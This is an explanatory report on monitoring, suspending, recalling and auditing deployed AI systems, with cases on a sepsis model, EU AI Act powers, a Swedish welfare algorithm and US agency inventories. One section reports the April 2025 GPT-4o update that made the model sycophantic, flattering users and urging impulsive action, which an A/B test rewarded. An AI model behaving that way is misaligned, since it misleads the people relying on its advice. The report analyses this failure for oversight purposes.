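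The index is also insensitive to changes in small groups. A tool that just meets the agency's criteria flags about 3.2% of claims. If that share doubled, 1,584 more people a month would lose their payments until someone checked. An index calculated on just two groups, flagged and unflagged claims, would be about 0.02. With the four score bands, the index might not change, because the extra flags could all come from people already in the highest band.

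Small samples cause the opposite problem. If a local office with 100 claims a month divided them into ten bands, random variation alone would push the index above 0.1 in about a third of months. A national agency with 50,000 claims would almost never see this happen by chance. Each organisation should therefore choose its own cut-offs, based on how many cases it has and how large a change would break its acceptance criterion. For the fraud tool, the agency could track the share of irregular work instead of the index, since it already knows that its approval stops being valid at about 11%.

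The index does not detect harm that leaves the inputs and scores unchanged. If parliament let claimants earn an extra €200 a month without declaring it, the same people might apply with the same incomes and scores, and the index would be zero. But the tool would still flag claimants for income they no longer had to declare. Only the results of investigations would reveal the problem.

If an investigation takes two months, the agency learns in June how the tool performed in April, but it can compare scores the same day. The agency can therefore use score comparisons as an early hint and confirmed errors as the evidence for a decision. It should also continue the pilot's random checks of unflagged claims.

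### A sepsis model that missed two-thirds of cases

A hospital study shows the risk of a buyer relying on the developer's figures. Epic, a US medical records software company, sold a model that warned staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of US hospitals had adopted it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Andrew Wong and colleagues checked the model against 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019.

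Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays. The model generated alerts in 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 (67%) of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the stays with alerts involved sepsis, so staff would have had to check about eight patients to find one case. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors hadn't promptly given antibiotics, the patients an alert could have helped most.

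Epic had reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Wong and colleagues found an AUC of 0.63. Epic replied that hospitals need to tune the model before using it. Changing the alert level would have shifted the balance between missed cases and false alarms without raising the AUC. In 2022, Epic revised the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data.

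A hospital could have discovered the problem quickly by comparing alerts with patients' final diagnoses. Michigan had about eight sepsis cases a day, or 112 in two weeks, and the model would have caught around 37 of them. If the hospital had required the model to catch at least 60% of cases, the minimum would have been about 67. A model that met this requirement would almost never catch as few as 37 by chance, so two weeks of records would have been enough to reopen the approval once the diagnoses were final.

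A drift index would probably have missed the model's poor performance, which was already present when the study began, because the scores might not have changed from month to month. Drift measures detect change from a baseline, so they are of little use if the system never worked well in that hospital.

A later study by Wong and other colleagues found a change that drift monitoring could have caught. When the COVID-19 pandemic reached 24 US hospitals in 2020, the model's total daily alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%, so the number of alerts per patient more than doubled. A simple count would have revealed this within days, but it wouldn't have shown that the extra alerts were wrong, because the patients who remained in hospital were probably sicker than usual. The increase would still have been a good reason to review a sample of the alerts.

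### Frequent alarms and missed ones

A more sensitive alarm catches problems earlier but goes off more often when nothing is wrong. Suppose the agency tracks 20 independent measures each month, one of which is the number of wrongful flags. In a normal month, the tool flags about 745 honest people, and that number typically varies by about 27 by chance. Then a change in the tool's data adds 68 wrongful flags a month, enough to push the count just over the agency's limit.

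| Chance of a false alarm, per measure | Chance of at least one false alarm a month | Chance of catching the change in its first month | Average time to catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | 80% | 1.2 months |
| 1% | 18% | 57% | 1.8 months |
| 0.1% | 2% | 28% | 3.6 months |

With the most sensitive setting, the agency gets about 12 false alarms a year. With the least sensitive, it gets about one every four years but takes 2.4 months longer on average to notice the change, and the tool wrongly flags about 160 more people in that time. If an analyst can rule out a false alarm in a day, avoiding those extra errors is well worth 12 days' work a year.

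If every alarm led to a full six-week reassessment, the agency would always be reassessing something, and managers would soon look for reasons to ignore the alarms. Staff also respond less carefully when most warnings turn out to be false, as doctors might with a sepsis alert that is wrong seven times out of eight. A sensitive alarm therefore works best when it leads first to a quick check by someone who can order a full reassessment.

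The agency shouldn't use the same setting for every measure. It can wait a month to see whether a small rise in processing time continues, because the delay does little damage. But if a claimant dies after the tool stops their payments, the agency should investigate immediately, even though one death is too few for a statistical test.

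## Stopping a system already in use

Stopping a system that people already use is harder than rejecting a proposal or pausing training (as OpenAI did in August 2026) because users may have nothing to replace it with. An organisation can stop a system temporarily or permanently, for some or all users.

| Form | What happens | Who may or must order it |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend | Use stops while someone investigates | Deployers must, under AI Act Article 26(5) |
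| Restrict | The system stays on for fewer people or purposes | Signatories of the Code, under Measure 4.2; national authorities, under Article 79; the European Commission, under Article 93 |
| Roll back | An earlier version replaces the current one | Usually the provider, by its own choice |
| Withdraw | New customers can't get the system, but existing ones keep it | Providers, under Article 20; also everyone listed under "Restrict" |
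| Recall | Existing customers lose the system too | The same as for withdrawal |
| Retire | The owner ends the system permanently | The owner, with NIST's GOVERN 1.7 as guidance |

The AI Act's definitions, which the European Commission reproduces, distinguish withdrawal from recall. If the vendor of the benefits agency's fraud tool withdraws it, other agencies can't buy it, but this agency can keep using it to stop payments. Taking the tool out of service at the agency requires a recall.

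### Who has to act

NIST's MANAGE 2.4 calls for ways to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" systems whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with their intended use, and for the people responsible to know that this is their job. The provision sets no deadline, and it is hard to apply to a system that does harm by working exactly as its owner intended.

The AI Act divides the duty to act between provider and deployer. *Article 20* requires a provider with reason to think that its high-risk system breaks the Act's requirements to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it immediately. The agency's duty as deployer, under *Article 26*, starts earlier. If the agency has reason to believe that the tool may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the vendor and the national authority, without first having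 to prove a breach. Both duties will apply to the fraud tool from December 2027.

If those responsible for a system don't act, the national authority can. Under the European Commission's *Article 79*, the authority evaluates a risky system and, if it finds a breach, gives the company at most 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall it. If the company doesn't take adequate action, the authority must restrict or remove the system itself. The 15 days start only after the evaluation, which has no time limit. This power has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79*, but until the high-risk requirements apply, there are few rules that a benefits tool could breach.

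The 2026 amendments give the AI Office sole responsibility for most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the office can order corrective action and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily income or turnover until it complies. The AI Office would therefore be responsible for a fraud tool that OpenAI built on its own model, while the national authority would be responsible if a vendor licensed the model to build the same tool.

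*Article 93* lets the European Commission "request" that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model itself, possibly after a formal dialogue. Although this is called a request, the Commission can fine a provider that refuses. On 11 September 2026, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said that it could recall models "in extreme cases". Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission hadn't publicly raised a recall over specific incidents before.

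Measure 4.2 of the Code (Samwald et al.) requires signatories to act when a model's risks are unacceptable, or when they can reasonably foresee that the risks soon will be. For a model already on the market, that can mean withdrawing or recalling it.

Governments can also stop a system using laws unrelated to AI risk frameworks. On 12 June 2026, the US government used export controls to order Anthropic to halt foreign access to its most advanced models. Reuters' *US Orders Anthropic To Halt Foreign Access To Its Most Advanced AI* (2026) reports that the government gave no specific details of its national security concern, and AFP's *US order cutting access to Anthropic's AI models sparks criticism* (2026) describes many objections. An order without reasons can stop a system quickly, but the company can't learn from it what to fix before restarting.

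### What each day of delay costs

Suppose the agency had launched its fraud tool at the 5% wrongful-flag rate it first estimated, and a fault in the payroll data then raised the rate to 8%. With 49,000 honest claims a month, the tool would wrongly flag 1,470 more people every month, or 49 a day. A rise from 1.5% to 4.5% would add the same number.

The agency needs 30 days to notice, because it relies on a monthly report. It takes another 10 days to decide, because a committee has to meet, and 5 days to switch the tool off. The number of extra people wrongly flagged is

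49 × (30 + 10 + 5) = 2,205.

Each day of delay harms 49 people, whichever delay it belongs to, so the agency should start with the days that take the least work to remove. The table's estimates of that work are rough guesses.

| Delay | Days now | Extra people wrongly flagged | Possible change | Days afterwards | Staff time to make the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 30 | 1,470 | Count flags every day | 2 | 10 days |
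| Deciding | 10 | 490 | Let one official suspend the tool alone | 1 | 2 days |
| Switching off | 5 | 245 | Build and rehearse a quick switch-off | 1 | 60 days |

Speeding up the decision takes the least work, about a quarter of a day for each day saved. Faster detection takes slightly more work per day saved, but it spares 1,372 people, three times as many as a faster decision. A faster switch-off takes 15 days of work for each day saved. With all three changes, the total falls from 2,205 people to 196.

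A daily count would reveal the fault quickly, because the number of flags would rise from about 108 a day to 157. Suppose the agency suspends the tool's automatic payment stops whenever it produces at least 140 flags on two days in a row. If claims arrive evenly and independently, chance alone would almost never trigger a suspension, while the fault would trigger one within the first two days about 87% of the time. Real claims bunch up after weekends and holidays, so the agency would have to set the limit from its own records.

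A jump in flags might reflect a wave of real fraud, so it doesn't prove that the new flags are wrong. But the agency can keep the flags and require a caseworker to check each one before any payment stops. If the system turns out to be working properly, the agency will have lost a few days of faster fraud control. Had it waited ten days for proof of a fault that turned out to be real, 490 more people would have lost their payments.

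### What has to be ready beforehand

These measures only work if someone has the authority to stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The agency therefore needs an official who can suspend the tool without asking permission, and a deputy to cover holidays. As with the launch decision, suspending the tool mustn't put the official's career at risk.

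The official also needs a fallback. An earlier version of the tool is the quickest option, if it still works with current data. Otherwise, the agency needs the manual fallback from its pilot. In GOVERN 6.2, NIST calls for contingency plans for failures in suppliers' high-risk systems and data. The June order against Anthropic shows why the plan should also cover a sudden loss of access. A foreign company whose product depended on one of the affected models needed a substitute immediately, even if the product itself had no fault.

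The next step is to tell the people who need to know. Article 20 requires the provider to inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers, but it doesn't mention the claimants whose payments stopped. NIST's MANAGE 4.3 includes affected communities among those to be told, but it is voluntary guidance. The agency could draft its letter to claimants before launch, leaving blanks for the dates and the cause.

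Switching off the tool does not restore payments to the people it has already flagged. In the 45 days of the example, the tool would flag about 7,080 people, of whom 5,880 would be honest. If the agency rechecks 100 files each working day, the last person waits about 14 weeks. The agency could instead restore every payment at once and check afterwards. That would put about 1,200 fraudulent claims back into payment for a while, but honest claimants would not have to wait for the agency to correct its mistake.

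To do either, the agency has to know whom the tool flagged. Article 26 requires deployers to keep the system's logs for at least six months, which is too short if a fault goes unnoticed for a year. A sensible agency would keep them at least until the appeal deadline passes.

Relying on people to appeal leaves many of them without a remedy. *'I just wanted to give up'* (Pradhan, Liss and Wells, 2026) describes Marie Noon, a disabled woman in Michigan who was eligible for Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes. She lost that coverage in 2025 because of an error in the state's benefits system, and spent months pushing before the state restored it. Even Noon, a former bank manager who is comfortable with computers, wanted to give up several times. An agency that finds a fault should therefore contact everyone affected, including those who never complained.

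### How OpenAI reversed a GPT-4o update

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, made it sycophantic, or too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

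Before launch, OpenAI's automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time.

The warning came from expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model. Some told OpenAI that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style and didn't specifically identify sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their unease against the favourable numbers and launched the model because users had liked it, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

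The A/B test was unlikely to catch this fault because it measured whether people liked the answers, and a model that flatters people will often do well on that measure. A larger test would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

Once the update was live, OpenAI moved quickly:

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI began releasing the update |
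| Friday 25 April | The release was complete |
| Sunday 27 April | It was clear that the model was misbehaving, and late that night OpenAI changed its standing instructions to reduce the harm |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI began restoring the previous version |
| Tuesday 29 April | Free users had the old version back, and paying users were to follow that day |

The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) describes the last case. OpenAI took about three days to notice the problem, less than a day to decide to roll back the update, and about a day to restore the old model. It restored the model carefully because a rushed rollback could have made the service unstable. Changing the model's instructions while it waited was a good decision, since this reduced the harm before the slower, more complete fix was ready.

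OpenAI could act this quickly because the previous version still existed, every copy ran on its own servers, and many users were there to notice the problem. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. With that many users, a fault lasting only a few days could still reach many people, and the rollback couldn't undo any bad advice they had already followed.

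OpenAI then changed its launch rules. It promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the A/B results looked good and the only evidence of a problem was indirect or came from testers' impressions. It added sycophancy tests, gave more weight to hands-on testing and planned to let volunteers try some updates early. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

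The first of these changes addresses the actual mistake, which was letting good numbers outweigh a vague warning. But OpenAI didn't specify how many testers must object, or how strongly, to stop a launch. A manager under pressure could still decide that "slightly off" isn't enough. Under a firmer rule, any tester's objection would delay the launch until someone had investigated the objection and written down the answer.

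### A Swedish benefits system that ran for 12 years

Sweden's Social Insurance Agency began using a machine-learning system in 2013 to score benefit applicants for risk of fraud. A high score automatically led to an investigation. The agency used the system on parents who claimed benefits for time off work to care for a sick child.

Official warnings came as early as 2016, when Sweden's Integrity Committee described the practice as "citizen profiling", according to Lighthouse Reports. In 2018, the inspectorate that supervises the agency concluded that the algorithm didn't treat applicants equally, but the agency rejected the analysis as flawed. Computer Weekly reports that a data protection officer at the agency warned in 2020 that it had no legal basis for profiling people.

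In November 2024, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet found that the system disproportionately and wrongly flagged women, people with foreign backgrounds, people on low incomes and people without degrees. The agency maintained that the system complied with Swedish law and that people entitled to benefits would receive them whether or not it flagged them. The data protection authority, IMY, opened an inquiry in June 2025. IMY's *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025) records that the agency took the system out of use just over a month before the agency replied on 5 September.

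The agency stopped the system within about two months of the inquiry opening, but seven years after the inspectorate's finding. In terms of the earlier calculation, most of that delay was time taken to decide to stop the system rather than to notice the problem. Better monitoring would have produced another warning, which the agency would also have rejected.

According to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*, the agency said it had suspended the system to assess its compliance with the AI Act, although the timing suggests that the inquiry prompted the stop. The agency said it had no plans to resume because employers now sent it absence data, which it expected to be fairly accurate.

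IMY closed the case on 18 November 2025 without further investigation, because the processing it meant to examine had ended. Closing the case saved effort, and it gives other agencies a reason to stop quickly when a regulator asks questions. However, IMY never decided whether 12 years of profiling had been lawful. The decision gave nothing to parents whom the system had wrongly flagged, and it did not prohibit the agency from turning the system back on.

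### Weights that nobody can recall

OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o because users reached the model through its servers. A developer that publishes a model's weights for download no longer controls the copies. The developer can withdraw the model by taking down the official download, but a recall would require everyone who has a copy to cooperate. If people have downloaded a model 10,000 times and 99% of them delete it on request, 100 copies remain, and anyone who has one can share it again.

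Under Article 93, the Commission could request a recall of a model whose weights are public, but the model could remain in use even if the developer did everything in its power to comply. The Code's commitment to protect a model's weights from theft also ends once they are public, because anyone can then obtain them. A developer should therefore treat publishing weights as irreversible and keep a larger safety margin than it would for a model it can switch off.

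Supporters of open models can reply that this permanence protects users. A hospital with its own copy keeps its system even if the supplier goes bankrupt, retires the model or receives an order from a foreign government. That argument is hard to dismiss after June 2026. It is strongest for models whose worst plausible misuse is modest, and much weaker for a model that could help someone attack a power grid, because the attacker's copy can't be withdrawn either.

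### When stopping does harm

People come to rely on systems, even flawed ones. In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5. Many users objected, and some felt they had lost a companion. Within days, the company restored the model for paying subscribers. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, with about two weeks' notice.

A sudden loss of a public service can do more damage. In 2026, a cyber-attack forced the UK's Department for Work and Pensions to take systems offline. Bureau of AI's *UK DWP hack that locked benefits claimants out of online services* (2026) reports that claimants couldn't log in for at least four days, some reported missed or late payments, and 600 civil servants moved to the phone lines. An agency that switched off an AI tool it depended on and had no fallback could face similar problems, although this case didn't involve withdrawing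 an AI system.

Sometimes it is better to keep a faulty system running for a while. Suppose a fault in a hospital's scheduling tool delays 6 patients a day. If staff switch to a manual process they haven't rehearsed, they delay 20 patients a day for the first three days and 2 a day after that. After d days, where d is at least 3, the tool would have delayed 6d patients and the manual process 60 + 2(d − 3). These totals are equal at 13.5 days, so stopping the tool would delay more patients than leaving it on if engineers can fix it within a week. If staff have rehearsed and delay only 8 patients a day for the first three days, the totals are equal at 4.5 days, and stopping is better if the repair takes the full week. Rehearsal therefore reduces the harm of a stop and makes it reasonable to stop sooner.

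This comparison assumes that all the delays are equally serious. If the faulty tool delays cancer patients and the manual process delays routine check-ups, the hospital should stop the tool at once. The hospital also has to comply with Article 26(5), which has no explicit exception for cases in which suspension would do more harm. But the Act's concept of risk comes from EU product law, which covers risks beyond what is reasonable and acceptable, so a deployer has some basis to argue that it can lawfully keep using the system briefly under close supervision.

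### Retiring a system for good

Retirement usually allows time to plan. In GOVERN 1.7, NIST calls for procedures to phase out systems safely, without increasing risks or making the organisation less trustworthy. The owner therefore needs a final round of risk identification, covering what depends on the system and what will replace it. The benefits agency might find that another office uses the tool's flags to plan staffing, or that the replacement has its own biases, as Amsterdam's caseworkers had.

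A retired model can still be dangerous if someone steals it. Under the Code, signatories must protect a model's weights until they securely delete them or make them public. The duty doesn't apply if the model is less capable than one that anyone can already download, so it will eventually stop applying to most old models.

Deleting a system too early can make its past decisions hard to explain. If a claimant appeals two years after losing a payment, the agency may need the old tool to work out why it flagged them. The agency could keep one copy offline, along with the logs, and delete both when the last appeal is over.

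## How to tell whether a review could have stopped a system

An organisation that keeps a system's logs for appeals should also keep its review records, because an auditor, a journalist or a court may later ask whether anyone could have stopped the system. A review could have stopped it only if some plausible result would have led someone with the necessary authority to reject the system before launch. A signature at the end of the file isn't enough to show this.

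One way to check is to imagine a worse result in the finished file and ask which written rule it would have broken, who would have had to be told, and what they would have had to do. For example, the benefits agency's fraud tool might have wrongly flagged 3% of honest claims in its final test instead of 1.5%. If the only consequence would have been a discussion among the project team, the review probably couldn't have stopped the tool.

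### Questions to ask of a finished file

The agency's 1.6% limit should appear in a document written before the first test results. The date on a cover page is easy to falsify, so the auditor should ask for the document's version history and compare it with the test logs and minutes. A late change isn't always suspicious, since a team may discover that it was measuring the wrong thing. But if a test gives 1.8% on Monday and the limit rises to 2% on Thursday, the team should have recorded a reason that would have been just as convincing if the result had been 1%. A team can also loosen a criterion without changing the number, for example by no longer counting a flag as wrongful if the claimant gets the money back within a week.

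The list of risks should date from before the design became expensive to change, which for the agency might be the day it signed the vendor's contract. The list should also have changed since then. A year of development and a pilot nearly always bring surprises, so an identical list at the end suggests that nobody used it. The auditor should check why entries were removed, and whether each remaining risk has an owner who can reduce it. For example, the vendor controls how many claims the tool flags, and the agency controls how many caseworkers check them. If the file names "the programme" as the owner of the resulting backlog, the vendor and the agency can each leave it to the other.

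The auditor also needs to know which official could have refused approval, and whether that official needed the agreement of anyone who gained from the launch. An organisation chart shows who the official reports to. Correspondence may reveal more, such as a draft refusal that went to the minister's office two days before the official signed an approval.

Past refusals and delays are good evidence that a refusal is possible, while a long run of approvals is evidence against it. A committee that refuses one proposal in ten on average would still approve 20 in a row about 12% of the time, but 50 in a row only about 0.5% of the time. However, teams may drop weak proposals because they expect a refusal, which would give the committee more influence than its voting record shows. The auditor can check for this by asking which proposals teams withdrew or rewrote before the meeting.

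If the official approved the tool with conditions, the file should contain the results of checking them. The table compares two records the agency might have kept.

| Question | Good record | Bad record |
|---|---|---|
| When did the agency set the limit? | It approved 1.6% on 3 March and began testing on 20 May | A limit of 2% first appears in the report that gives the result, 1.8% |
| When did it list the risks? | It listed 14 before signing the contract, then added 9 and closed 3, with reasons | It listed all 14 in the week before launch |
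| Who could refuse? | An official outside the project, who had already postponed the launch once | The project's sponsor, after consulting the vendor |
| Did anyone check the conditions? | In June, 792 of 800 suspensions had a recorded reason, and the agency reversed the other 8 | "Appropriate oversight is in place" |

An agency with the good record could still have made a bad decision, for instance by setting a limit far too lenient. The bad record doesn't prove that the tool is harmful, but if it is, the review did little to protect claimants.

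### What US agencies wrote down

US federal agencies had until 3 April 2026 to adopt M-25-21's minimum practices for high-impact AI or stop using it. They list their uses of AI in public inventories. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) covers 41 agencies that reported more than 3,600 uses in 2025, of which 445 were high-impact. More than 85% of the high-impact uses already deployed lacked some of the required information about reducing risks.

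That percentage measures record-keeping. An agency may have tested a tool carefully and left the field blank, or filled it in after very little testing. The percentage has probably fallen since. Veterans Affairs reported 215 of the 445 high-impact uses (GovExec, 2026), and by April it had filled in the nine compliance fields for all 90 it had deployed.

When the deadline passed, reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes a wide range of responses:

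| Response | Examples |
|---|---|
| Stopped or moved back | Veterans Affairs retired four deployed uses or returned them to pre-deployment. Labor said it had paused or ended any use that fell short. |
| Reclassified as not high-impact | The Environmental Protection Agency did this with a records system, and Energy with two Microsoft Copilot tools. |
| Still incomplete | NASA hadn't finished an independent review of its one high-impact use. |
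| No public update | Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, and Homeland Security had posted nothing new. |

The four uses at Veterans Affairs are the best evidence here that the rule could stop a system, though an auditor should confirm that staff stopped using the tools. Official statements weren't always reliable. A NASA spokesperson said the agency's high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but NASA's inventory listed the monitoring protocols as still in progress.

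Reclassification is harder to judge. An office assistant such as Copilot may well not belong in the high-impact category, but removing the label also removes the requirements. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Agencies had flagged some of these as affecting rights or safety in 2024. Of that group, 175 kept a high-impact label and 32 lost it, including nine that the Justice Department used for law enforcement. The definition had narrowed between the two inventories, from AI that "significantly influences" an outcome to AI that is its "principal basis". Some of the 32 changes may therefore be correct under the new definition, even though the risk to the people affected is the same.

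The usual argument for a lower label is that a person reviews the output. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, calls this argument a fallacy when the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) relies on it. For example, DHS decided that ELITE, a tool that extracts people's addresses from records for immigration officers, isn't high-impact because officers validate each lead. DHS could test that claim in a training exercise by including leads it knows are wrong and counting how many the officers reject. If the officers accept most of the wrong leads, the tool is largely making the decision.

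Formal waivers were rare. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires agencies to report them, but FedScoop found that most inventories didn't mention any. Energy had waived the independent review of a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, although it didn't classify the tool as high-impact. A low number of waivers is weak evidence of compliance, because agencies don't need a waiver for a tool they relabel as not high-impact, and those that leave the field blank may never have asked for one. The number could also rise, because DHS's chief AI officer can now waive any requirement in the department's AI directive, including its rules on prohibited uses, according to Wilkinson's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026).

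### Late assessments and unowned risks

Inspectors can examine the systems listed in inventories, though usually only a few of them. Bracken (2026) reports in *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* that the US tax agency's inspector general examined five AI uses and found testing documents for one. Staff said they had checked the data for all five but hadn't made it a priority to document or standardise the checks. Five cases are too few to estimate a rate for the whole agency, and the missing documents don't prove that the staff were wrong. Without them, though, nobody can repeat the checks or find out whether a bad result would have mattered.

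In September, nearly six months after the deadline, the tax agency also agreed to complete impact assessments for high-impact systems it had already deployed. Late assessments can still uncover problems, but the people who write them know that a serious finding could mean switching off a system their colleagues use every day, so they may look for ways to justify the existing design.

DHS's inventory shows that a complete form can contain very little evidence. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of 20 agencies' inventories for 2022. It found the required information in DHS's January 2026 inventory, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026), but GAO didn't check whether the systems worked.

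One of the entries covers Mobile Fortify, an app that immigration officers use to identify people from photos of their faces. When asked about monitoring for harm to privacy and civil rights, DHS answered that "sufficient monitoring protocols have been established" but gave no results or error rate. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argue in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that DHS hasn't met even the administration's minimal transparency standards. An earlier audit by the department's inspector general found that DHS had left 66 AI uses out of its public reporting without formal justification.

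In the same entry, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) says it uses the app but doesn't own, train, test or evaluate the matching models, which Customs and Border Protection (CBP) operates. This division can be reasonable, since one agency can run a model for several others. However, an auditor would need to find out which agency counts wrong matches in ICE's operations, and which official can suspend the app if there are too many. Otherwise, ICE could blame errors on the model while CBP blames them on how ICE uses it.

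Canadian federal departments have to publish their impact assessments. In 2024, Joanna Redden of Western University published a register of 303 automated tools in the federal government, when the government had published only 18 assessments. The directive that requires assessments applies only to tools used in administrative decisions and exempted many older ones, so the gap between the two numbers doesn't show how often departments broke the rules. The number of assessments also doesn't show whether any of them changed a design.

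### New York City's audits of hiring tools

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 30% of men and 27% of women, the impact ratio for women is 27/30, or 0.9. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without violating that law, although the employer might be violating other discrimination laws.

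For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching for these summaries and found 116 audits in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. In 83%, race or sex was missing for some applicants.

Missing data can change the result considerably. Suppose a tool selects 60 of 200 men and 54 of 200 women, and 50 other applicants didn't state their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, it selected 54 of 250 women, and the ratio of women's selection rate to men's falls from 0.9 to 0.72. Under this kind of worst-case assumption, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the ratios they could check might have been below 0.8. If the missing applicants resembled the others, the share was 28%. The true figure is unknown, but the worst case is unlikely because it assigns every missing applicant to one group.

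Some audits had little connection to real hiring. The law allows test data when an employer has too few real applicants, and in some cases the auditors generated random scores for invented applicants. Employers and auditors also posted new audits at the same web address as the old ones, which erased the earlier results. Anyone checking whether a tool or an audit method had changed needed a saved copy of the earlier audit.

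The study can't show how many employers broke the law. It found audits for about 2% of the 500 largest US companies, but an employer can decide that its tool falls outside the law because a person makes the final choice. Earlier researchers called a missing audit "null compliance" because it doesn't prove a violation. The study would also miss some of the law's successes, since an employer that dropped its tool after a terrible result would have had no reason to publish anything.

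Enforcement was weak too. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the New York State Comptroller's review of the city's work from July 2023 to June 2025. City officials had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the department responsible. Potential problems aren't confirmed violations, but the gap suggests that the city's check could miss most of the problems it was meant to find. The city has agreed to most of the recommended changes.

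*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules also let auditors decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The employer hires the auditor, so a strict auditor risks losing business to a more lenient one. Gerchick and colleagues describe one auditor that reported whether tools "passed" its standards, even when most applicants' demographic data was missing. They found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. Clients whose tools failed may have chosen not to publish the audits, but job applicants would still see only passes.

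### What ratings of company frameworks measure

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the safety policies of 12 frontier AI companies. All 12 include some form of accountability. Nine set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development. Six do both, and one, Cohere's, does neither.

This comparison helps find gaps, but it counts a vague condition the same as a strict one. It also goes out of date quickly. METR counted Anthropic among the companies with both conditions based on version 2.2 of its policy, two months before the company dropped its required pause.

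*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) graded the same 12 companies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so companies could improve a lot by copying one another. Common weaknesses included having no numerical limits on risk and no clear thresholds for pausing development.

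The *AI Safety Index* from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, grades companies' conduct as well as their documents. In December 2025, its expert panel gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five companies a D or D−.

The low scores are a reason for concern, but they depend on how the raters weighted each criterion. A score for a document also can't show what a company will do under pressure. OpenAI scored poorly and still halted part of its training in August 2026, while another company might ignore an excellent framework. An auditor reviewing a particular release would learn more from the dated test results and the messages between the people who made the decision.

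### How independent are the outside reviewers?

A reviewer who depends on the company has a reason to be lenient, even without explicit pressure. Anthropic's policy addresses this by barring organisations with a financial stake in the company from reviewing its Risk Reports. The individual reviewers and their managers can't have financial interests or close personal relationships there. The policy also advises against reviewers whose revenue and success depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies. An organisation that gets 90% of its income from AI companies would pass that test, although losing the work could still close it down.

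Anthropic must arrange an external review of a Risk Report if the report covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold and redactions prevent readers from properly judging the risk. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund criticised these conditions as narrow and said the policy relies too much on self-reporting. Anthropic has since let its Long-Term Benefit Trust request a review in other cases, which partly answers the criticism.

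About once a year, a third party also checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedural commitments. The policy excludes "substantive outcomes" from this review, so a reviewer could confirm that Anthropic published its reports on time and obtained the right approvals, but wouldn't judge whether the risks were acceptable. The review is still useful, because a company that skips steps when it is busy may also skip the one that would have stopped a release.

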